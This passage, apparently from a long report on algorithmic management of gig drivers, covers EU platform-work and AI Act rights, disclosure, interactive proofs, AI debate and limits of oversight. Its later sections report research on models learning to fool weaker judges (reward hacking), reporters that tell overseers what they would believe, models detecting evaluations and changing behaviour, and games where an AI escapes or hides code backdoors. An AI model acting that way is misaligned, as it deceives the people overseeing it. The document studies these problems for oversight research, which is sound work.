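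Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers what it monitors and which kinds of decisions its systems make or support. The platform must also disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, including how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the decisions. Workers must get a concise version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also ask for the detailed version, which their representatives automatically receive before the platform starts using the system. Job applicants must get a short account of any system used in recruitment.

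Drivers also have a right to their own records, including their ratings, and can have the platform send them directly to a third party. A union could build its own database from these records. Under Article 20, platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and must not monitor it. This channel may matter as much as any of the disclosures, because the pact in the trip example was possible only if drivers could agree on it.

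Under Articles 10 and 11, only a human being may suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect, provide a contact person with the authority to discuss it, and answer a request for review within two weeks. These rights could correct many mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

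These rules would help the driver with a trip worth 14, but less than she might hope. She could ask why she was offered 6, and a good answer might show that her record of accepting low offers had counted against her. That would help her predict how the platform is likely to treat her next refusal. But the Directive does not explicitly require the platform to reveal what the trip is worth to it. Under Article 17, representatives can get the average income and weekly hours of regular workers, which would help them judge whether pay is falling, but not whether the platform could afford to pay 12.

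Article 13 is probably the most promising provision. It lets workers' representatives bring in an expert of their choice when the platform plans to introduce or substantially change an automated system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's expenses, provided they are proportionate. This is better than an audit in which the company both chooses and pays the auditor, because the people who need the advice choose who gives it.

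Only the representatives of platform workers have the right to an expert, and the Directive defines platform workers as people with an employment contract or relationship. Article 15 lists the rights that representatives of self-employed people can use, and the right to an expert isn't among them. A driver's access to expert help may therefore depend on whether she is legally an employee. The Directive makes employment easier to establish by presuming it where the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise.

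Courts and regulators can order a platform to produce evidence, including confidential evidence. The maximum fine for breaching the rules on algorithms is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for serious breaches of the GDPR.

### After the deadline

Each member state has to write a directive into national law before it binds companies, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, that all but four of the 27 had missed it. The Hungarian journalist Haász (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the Directive into law.

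Simet and Bacciarelli note that just before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most can't yet use the new rights against the companies that manage them. The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take them to court, and in 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive.

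Workers in the other countries still rely on older laws, under which regulators can already impose heavy penalties. In August 2026, more than three months before the Directive's deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But most drivers still lack a routine right to see the main parameters of these systems and to have an expert interpret them. Without that right, they have to start with a complaint or a lawsuit.

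### An AI Act right with an awkward start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation beyond platforms. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system, a category that covers many uses in hiring, education and access to essential services. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can do so even if a human made the final choice. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

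It is hard to tell when this right begins. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer could make what looks like a fairly strong argument that its hiring software isn't yet legally high-risk.

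Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. An employer that keeps using an unchanged system from 2026 might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it might still owe one under the GDPR.

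The Council of the European Union (2026) justifies the postponement by citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The delays in setting up those authorities are themselves a problem, because the scheme relies on regulators. When the amendment came out, only a handful of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

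### Developers and their outside readers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use only internally. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish, but must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

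Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, though they have until August 2027 for models already on the market. The Commission can demand further information under Article 91 of the AI Act and can fine developers for misleading answers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. These powers go well beyond what a member of the public can do with a published report.

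Such access matters most when a published report leaves out something important. For example, a developer might report that its model monitoring works well but withhold several incidents that the monitoring missed, because the details would help attackers.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring and no way to know it. This is a single review, and outsiders have to take METR's word for what the examples contain. Even so, it is a good argument for sending sensitive material to a qualified reader, since otherwise it is likely that no outsider would see it. SB 53 requires developers to report how far they involved outside evaluators, but it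 doesn't require them to involve any.

### Whether anyone reads the disclosures

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure mostly fails. They say lawmakers like it because it looks cheap and offends almost nobody, but the people it is supposed to help don't read the disclosures, don't understand what they read and don't use it to make better decisions. Simplifying each notice wouldn't solve this, because people receive far too many of them. A driver might read and understand one clear page about a dispatch system, but she also gets notices from her bank, her insurer, her landlord and fifty apps.

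Good evidence shows that people rarely read the terms disclosed to them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A driver whose income depends on a rating has more at stake than a software buyer, so she would presumably read more. But reading rates would have to rise enormously before most drivers read a detailed account of a pricing system.

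Kate Crawford and Mike Ananny, who study technology and media, argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that someone can inspect a system, even its code, and still not know how it behaves, because its behaviour also depends on data, on the people who run it and on later changes. They add that an organisation can hide important facts among a mass of trivial ones, and that people who learn of a harm may have no power to stop it. Disclosure can then make things worse by suggesting that those people have only themselves to blame.

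One reply is that disclosure can work if it is short and arrives when people are making a choice. The usual example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have displayed hygiene grades in their windows since 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the evidence did not support the health result. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and illness afterwards fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

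A grade is also more useful to diners than to drivers. A diner who sees a C can eat elsewhere, but a driver who learns that her platform scores badly on fairness may have no other platform to work for. She needs more specific information, such as whether she will be offered less work if she refuses trips.

Expert help is a better answer. Ten thousand drivers don't each have to read a pricing manual if one competent person reads it for them and tells them what to do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns ordinary people facing a notice alone, so it is weak evidence against relying on the expert under Article 13 or a regulator with the formula. Ananny and Crawford's objection is harder to answer, because an expert can also see a system without understanding it. She would need to test the system on new cases and re-examine it after it changes, and the drivers would need some way to act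 on what she found. The Directive partly meets these needs by requiring consultation before major changes and an evaluation of the systems' effects at least every two years.

### Whether secrecy protects something worthwhile

Companies object that a platform may spend years paying to develop a good pricing model, and if it had to give the details to anyone who asked, a rival could copy the model for almost nothing. Fewer companies would then bother to develop good models, and drivers and passengers might both be worse off. Another objection is that people who know exactly how a system scores them will game it.

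The argument is strong against publication but weaker against confidential disclosure to a court, a regulator or an expert bound to secrecy. EU law already has procedures for confidential disclosure. In trade-secret cases, judges can restrict access to documents and hearings to a small number of people, who must include the lawyers and at least one person from each side. Judges can also publish their rulings with the secret passages removed. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, disputed material likewise goes to the regulator or court before anyone decides what the individual may see.

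The case for secrecy also depends on whom the company keeps information from. Under EU law, a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret. The usual economic defence concerns the value that comes from rivals not knowing, which rewards a company for inventing something. But some of the value may come from drivers not knowing. If the platform earns more because a driver doesn't know that her trip is worth 14, secrecy helps it to pay her less and doesn't reward it for a better pricing model.

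Anything the platform tells thousands of drivers will soon reach its competitors. That is a reason to let only a regulator or an expert see the full model, and to give drivers only the few facts that bear on their own pay. A competitor would gain little from learning why one driver's offer dropped, although a few thousand such explanations could reveal much of the pricing rule.

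## The case for checking claims instead of understanding the system

A company that refuses to publish its pricing model could still prove particular claims about it, such as that it priced every driver's trips by the same rule. Supporters of this approach want the people being managed to be able to test the few claims that matter to them, without needing insight into the whole system. They rely on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Most people, for example, can check a finished sudoku in a few minutes, even if they could never have solved it.

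### Proving that two graphs differ

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how well a weak party can check a strong one by questioning it. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has very little. The verifier should nearly always accept a true claim and nearly always reject a false one, whatever the prover says.

*Interactive proofs*, a chapter of a draft textbook, introduces the idea with soft drinks. Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours them into two unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left, and then asks her which is which. If she is right 50 times in a row, he can believe her, because someone guessing would manage that about once in a quadrillion attempts. Arthur doesn't need to know how she does it or taste the difference himself.

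The standard mathematical example uses graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, like a map of towns and roads. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by listing the new names, which the verifier checks line by line. Showing that no renaming works is much harder. With only 20 points, a prover would have to rule out more than two quintillion renamings, and mathematicians know of no short written proof that works for every pair.

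*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) describes how a verifier can check a prover's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, meaning that renaming the points of one cannot turn it into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which graph the result came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful prover can always work out which. If they are isomorphic, the copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time.

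A false claim survives k rounds with probability at most 2^−k, which is about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and one in a million after 20. No amount of computing power helps a lying prover, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the verifier's choice.

The verifier is protected because the prover doesn't know which graph she chose. A prover who could see her choice would name the right graph every time, even if it couldn't tell the two apart. In a more roundabout protocol, she makes her random choices openly, but the prover must still be unable to foresee them. If it could predict all her questions, it could write out its answers in advance as one ordinary proof, and the questioning would add nothing. Choosing at random matters when the managing side is good at predicting people. A platform may learn which records an auditor usually opens, but it can't predict which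 ones she will pick by rolling dice.

By 1990, mathematicians had proved that interactive proofs, in which a checker asks a prover random questions, cover exactly the class of problems called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

Goldreich and colleagues also showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, any claim that has a short, checkable proof also has a "zero-knowledge" proof, from which the verifier learns only that the claim is true. In principle, a platform could publish a cryptographic commitment to its pricing rule, which fixes the rule without revealing it, and then prove that each offer came from that rule while keeping it secret. This would address much of the worry about rivals copying the model. Drivers would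 know that the platform was sticking to one rule, though not whether the rule was any good.

### Checks by people who make mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for the mistakes people make, unlike the verifier in these proofs, who never misreads a graph. In their protocol, a person questions an AI system about one fixed claim, and each check the claim passes counts as evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or the rounds run out.

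Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often a person checking an AI's claims will accept a false one, whatever the AI answers. The limit requires known bounds on how often a single check lets a false claim through and how often the person gets a check wrong. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

Suppose a platform says that all its offers followed the published rule, but 1 percent broke it. An auditor who checks 300 offers at random has only about a 5 percent chance of missing every bad one. If the platform's claim is true but the auditor wrongly flags 1 percent of good records, the chance of completing 300 checks without a false alarm is also only about 5 percent. The auditor can recheck each flagged record, but that takes time.

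Breaking a large check into small ones can help because people make fewer mistakes on easy tasks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person checks the product of two large tables of numbers. For the same total effort, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, but multiplying the tables directly doesn't. However, the researchers assumed the figures for mental effort, and their simulations used only AI systems.

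Random checks are bad at finding rare faults. If the platform broke its rule for one offer in a million, the auditor would almost certainly miss it. She would need help from someone who knew where to look.

### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed getting that help from a second AI system. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

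"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI debaters advise a human judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of everything there is to know about both places. If both debaters are good enough, this line is evidence about all the others, because each debater would have chosen a better one if it existed.

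A debate can also reduce a huge question to a tiny one. Irving and colleagues show this by counting prime numbers, but the same method would work for a payroll. Suppose one system claims that a platform paid its drivers €10 million for a million trips, and its opponent thinks the total is false. The first system has to give a subtotal for each half of the trips. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After 20 such steps a single trip remains, and the judge only has to check one receipt.

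The theorem in the paper replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If Alice makes one statement x and nobody replies, she can win whenever some x makes H answer yes. If Bob may reply with y, she needs an x that survives every possible y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Longer debates add more alternating moves, as in ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …. Every problem in PSPACE can be written this way, with a number of moves that grows only polynomially. Alice chooses the "there is" moves and Bob the "for every" moves, so with perfect play Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. A limited judge can therefore settle any PSPACE question by watching one perfectly played debate. Interactive proofs cover the same class, but a debate's judge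 doesn't have to toss coins, because the opponent does the probing.

A small experiment supported the idea. A program had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two debating programs chose which pixels to reveal.

The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who evaluates the final position correctly. In practice, training has to bring the debaters close to perfect play, and the debaters must not collude. Irving and colleagues add that debaters must be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. In the payroll example, the last receipt settles the matter only if the platform couldn't have forged it.

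Drivers would also need an opponent that was really trying to beat the platform's system. If the platform trained and ran both debaters, drivers would have to trust it not to make the opponent hold back. A union could supply its own debater, but that debater would have to be about as capable as the platform's.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Perfect play is demanding because, in the original theory, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against an opponent that can use exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so they lose the advantage of focusing on one piece of evidence, such as a receipt.

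Debates that do zoom in have a different weakness, called the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into in 2020 when they had people debate tricky physics questions. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces, so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show how a debater can win with a false claim. Alice claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice splits the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, which is so hard that widely used encryption depends on it.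 He has to guess, so he will probably pick a range that contains no factor and lose the debate, even though Alice's original claim is false.

The solution is to let Bob be uncertain. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she gets the direction right.

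Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same one level down, his error is at most about 0.01. Alice therefore gains no advantage from a flaw that she can't find either. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't reliably fault, without using too much more computation than she does.

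Some honest arguments also lose. Bob can defeat a long chain of reasoning by doubting each link a little, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10. If all the efficient arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects that answer, which is safer than accepting a false one.

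The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, presumably a faint signal to train on. The bound on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few subclaims at each level. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

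### How well weaker judges do

The theory can't show whether real judges pick the right side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges about little-known developments in science and technology, such as those in the history of supersonic aircraft. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

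Before reading a debate, 41.3 percent of judges chose the right one of two answers, and afterwards 57.6 percent did. When a single AI argued for one assigned answer, a setup called consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). Hearing opposing arguments therefore seems to help people, though chance is 50 percent, so debate took these judges from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it. Weighted voting among several judges was most accurate, at 65.3 percent, which is a point in favour of drivers judging together.

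People also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding, jargon, logical fallacies or heavy use of an early impression. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen one would probably have a smaller effect. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts could have a larger effect, since it would have learned which manipulations work.

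Debate helps most clearly when the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let debaters quote from a text hidden from the judge, and debate beat consultancy. Later experiments found smaller gains when the judge could read everything. This suggests that debate is better at closing gaps in data than gaps in reasoning power. Closing the data gap would still help drivers a good deal, because they can't see the platform's records.

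The judge could also be an AI system, perhaps an older one that people trust more. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but most AI judges showed no comparable gain. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer.

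The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so a union might not need to pay for a long debate.

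The weakest judges may do better when AI consultants cooperate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two consultants tried to settle their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved results by an average of 6.3 percent for the weakest judges but slightly worsened them for stronger ones. The danger is that cooperative consultants will agree on something false.

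Developers mainly want debate for training, where a model has many chances to learn a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and then held up. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed nearly half of the gap.

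This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how large a difference in ability oversight can bridge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. From the results, they estimated how often a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, would succeed across a total gap of 400 points.

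| Game | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a backdoor hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate did best because stronger models were better judges but hardly any better at winning as debaters. It still failed about half the time, and its estimated success rate falls further when the system being overseen is stronger. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other. Because the games are simple and the models date from early 2025 or before, the exact figures matter less than how heavily success depends on the task.

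### What the system knows and what people would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, explains why it is difficult to take the simpler approach of asking an AI system for an answer it already has. The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, so the people still see a diamond. The AI may well have detected that the diamond is gone, but that information is stored in numbers that nobody can read.

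Developers could train a reporter, an extra component that reads those numbers and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases where people were confident of the answer. A reporter that translates the system's information would give the expected answers in those cases, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer.

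The two reporters give the same answers whenever people are right, so you can't tell them apart by their good training scores. If people got some of the training cases wrong, the reporter that imitates them would even score higher. The reporters differ when the camera footage misleads people, which is when the truth matters most and when nobody can supply the correct label. A reporter attached to a dispatch system could learn to tell auditors that a driver's pay fell because demand was weak, if the auditors would have concluded that from their charts.

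The Alignment Research Center examined a series of training methods meant to favour the honest reporter and described how each might still produce the imitator. An interactive proof avoids this problem because the verifier's check doesn't depend on the prover's honesty. But that works only for claims with a good test, and many claims that matter to managed people don't have one.

### Judgement without steps

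Debate and small checks both assume that someone can break a justification into pieces. In *Limits to Legibility*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2022) doubts that this is always possible, using AlphaGo as his example. Part of the program searches through possible moves, and anyone can follow the resulting sequences of board positions. The more important part is a neural network that estimates how promising a position is, using something like intuition. These estimates come from a huge number of past games, and no short list of reasons would reproduce them.

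Demanding reasons anyway can do harm. Kulveit points out that AlphaGo could easily pick a few sequences of play that happened to agree with its network. These sequences might convince a human player, who would still have only a superficial idea of why the program preferred a move. Someone can also refute a weak argument that an expert made up on request, and then discard the expert's sound judgement, which never depended on that argument.

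Irving and colleagues also use Go, but as one of their best cases. A novice can't judge a brilliant move, but she can watch two strong programs play the game out and count the score. The two views are compatible, because Go has a final score that everyone accepts. Without such a score, a debate about a hunch can't be settled this way. If a hiring system rejects an applicant because something in her record resembles the records of thousands of earlier hires who did poorly, nobody can observe the career she would have had.

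Kulveit suggests that people who rely on intuition should describe the experience behind it and how often it has been right. People can check a managing system in a similar way, without following its reasoning. For example, a platform that says it can predict which drivers will quit could make sealed forecasts and let the union open them a year later. The method needs many similar cases with known outcomes, so it wouldn't help much with a decision that comes up only once.

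### Questions nobody thinks to ask

All these methods begin with a claim. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees, for instance, apply to a single fixed statement that is definitely true or false. Somebody has to choose that statement, and if the platform chooses, it will presumably offer statements it can prove. A debate is a little more open, since an opponent can bring up facts the judge hadn't considered, but only to attack the answer under discussion.

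The people being managed therefore need some insight into the system before they can check anything useful. A union that collects complaints will think of more questions than one driver would, and an expert who has seen other platforms will think of even more. But their questions will mostly be about practices that someone has already encountered, and a system that is much better than people at finding profitable patterns may use one that nobody has noticed.

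Random tests and final receipts can't settle a broad question, such as whether the system does anything drivers would object to if they understood it. Drivers would need a reporting model that accurately discloses the system's information, and training might instead have produced one that gives answers they would find believable. A driver might be able to verify narrower claims, such as that her pay matched every quote, that the quotes all came from one rule and that the rule ignored her postcode. Even if all these claims were true, the platform could still have sent her its worst offers in the week her rent was due.

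## The case that insight from below cannot keep up

Visibility, disclosure and checking only help if someone on the managed side can judge the information they produce. To judge a pricing rule, a union can hire an expert who knows as much about pricing as the platform's staff. If the platform handed its decisions to a system that reasoned far better than any expert, the union could not hire anyone comparable. On the fourth view, disclosure stops restoring the balance once the gap in capability is large enough, and people should look for protection that doesn't depend on insight. This goes further than Schneier's objection that information is worth more to the powerful, because in this case the weaker side might get almost no use from it.

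### An assumption about rulers and ruled

According to Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), theories of government assume a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rost, who directs an institute on the governance of superintelligence, calls this parity cognitive comparability.

John Rawls required rulers to justify their power with reasons that citizens could follow. Joseph Raz asked for less, arguing that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have, even if they can't follow its thinking. But they must still be able to judge its track record. Both philosophers assumed that people can assess their rulers, an assumption nobody had much reason to spell out because every ruler so far has been human.

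Rost tests it on an imaginary AI authority far more capable than any human institution. A constitution limits the AI to a narrow field, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human bodies can suspend or dissolve it, and must periodically renew its mandate. The AI also at least tries to do its job. It still fails four of six tests, for reasons that would apply to any version of it.

| Test | What it asks for | Verdict on the AI authority |
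|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | It answers to a body that can penalise it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest its power over them | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better institutions might help |
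| Resilience | Government carries on if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Better research tools might reveal reasoning that is now hidden, but they wouldn't help with legitimacy if people could read the reasoning in full and still not follow it. Restricting the AI to arguments people can follow would give up much of the advantage that made it worth appointing.

Subsidiarity fails more gradually. Each time the AI did a job better than a legislature, the legislature would have a good reason to give it another job, and after enough sensible votes the legislature would have little left to decide. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system, though several systems that checked one another might solve that.

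Rost also argues that some of the tests would stop working as separate safeguards. Legislators may struggle to follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation hit the target, question the governor and appoint another one. If one check is weak, the others still work. With the AI authority, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all weaken together, because each needs someone who can evaluate the system independently. A union facing a dispatch system of this kind couldn't judge its explanation for a fall in pay, so it wouldn't know whether to demand a penalty or what to contest.

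One objection is that this result is circular. The tests come from democratic theory, which expects people to understand and challenge those who govern them, so an authority that nobody can understand is bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but the verdict on legitimacy still follows almost directly from how he defines the AI. The argument that separate checks would fail together is more informative, because it identifies what those checks all depend on.

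### Six arrangements that already exist

Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the six tests to real arrangements as they stood in early 2026 and rates each one strong, adequate, strained or failing on every test. The arrangements are listed below from the smallest capability asymmetry to the largest, except for nuclear inspection, which is included only because people often propose it as a model for AI.

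| Arrangement | Tests rated strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | 1 |
| The EU AI Act | 3 |
| International nuclear inspection | 2 |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The numbers are higher towards the bottom, but this is weak evidence. Rost did all the ratings alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. The most capable systems also have the weakest rules, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of bad institutional design. Without the voluntary commitments, the remaining AI arrangements score 3, 1, 3 and 4, which shows no clear trend. Medical devices do best even though their software is more sophisticated than the sentencing scores, probably because the regulator has long experience and can order recalls.

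Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six arrangements and legitimacy in four, compared with three each for corrigibility and resilience. Rost's explanation is that an official can order a shutdown without understanding a system, but nobody can assess reasons they don't understand. This makes sense, though a difference of one or two cases is weak evidence.

The paper is more useful on when disclosure works. COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is a fairly simple statistical model that its developer claimed as a trade secret. If a court forced the developer to disclose it, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it. By contrast, some frontier AI models can detect with nearly 80 percent accuracy when evaluators are testing them, and adjust their behaviour. An evaluator with full access to such a model's internals may still be unable to tell what it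 will do in ordinary use.

Rost therefore suggests that disclosure fails when a system adapts to its examiners, regardless of how capable it is otherwise. A very powerful climate model that never reacts to its examiners should stay governable through disclosure, while a weaker system that games its tests may not. A dispatch system that set prices without regard to who was checking would also be more likely to stay governable this way.

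Checking has a similar limit. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being better engineers than the people who built them, but nobody can count an AI system's capabilities that way. A test can show that a system has a dangerous skill, but a system that fails the test may still have the skill.

### Domination by a manager who means well

The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On his account, as Rost presents it, people are not free if anyone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that capacity is never used. By this standard, a dispatch system dominates its drivers if it can cut off any of them for any reason and nobody can stop it. This holds even if the system pays every driver well and they like their offers, because it could withdraw those offers at any time.

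The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost argues that such reforms would not help if the domination comes from the capability gap itself. A legal power to override the system is of little use if the system can always get around it.

But people don't always need to understand something to contest it. Under Ferreira's proposal, a user can dismiss an assistant she doesn't understand, and drivers could vote to replace a dispatch system as long as the vote was binding. The vote would give drivers some control, but it would be crude. They couldn't tell which decisions were arbitrary, so they would sometimes dismiss a fair system and keep an unfair one.

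### What people could bargain with

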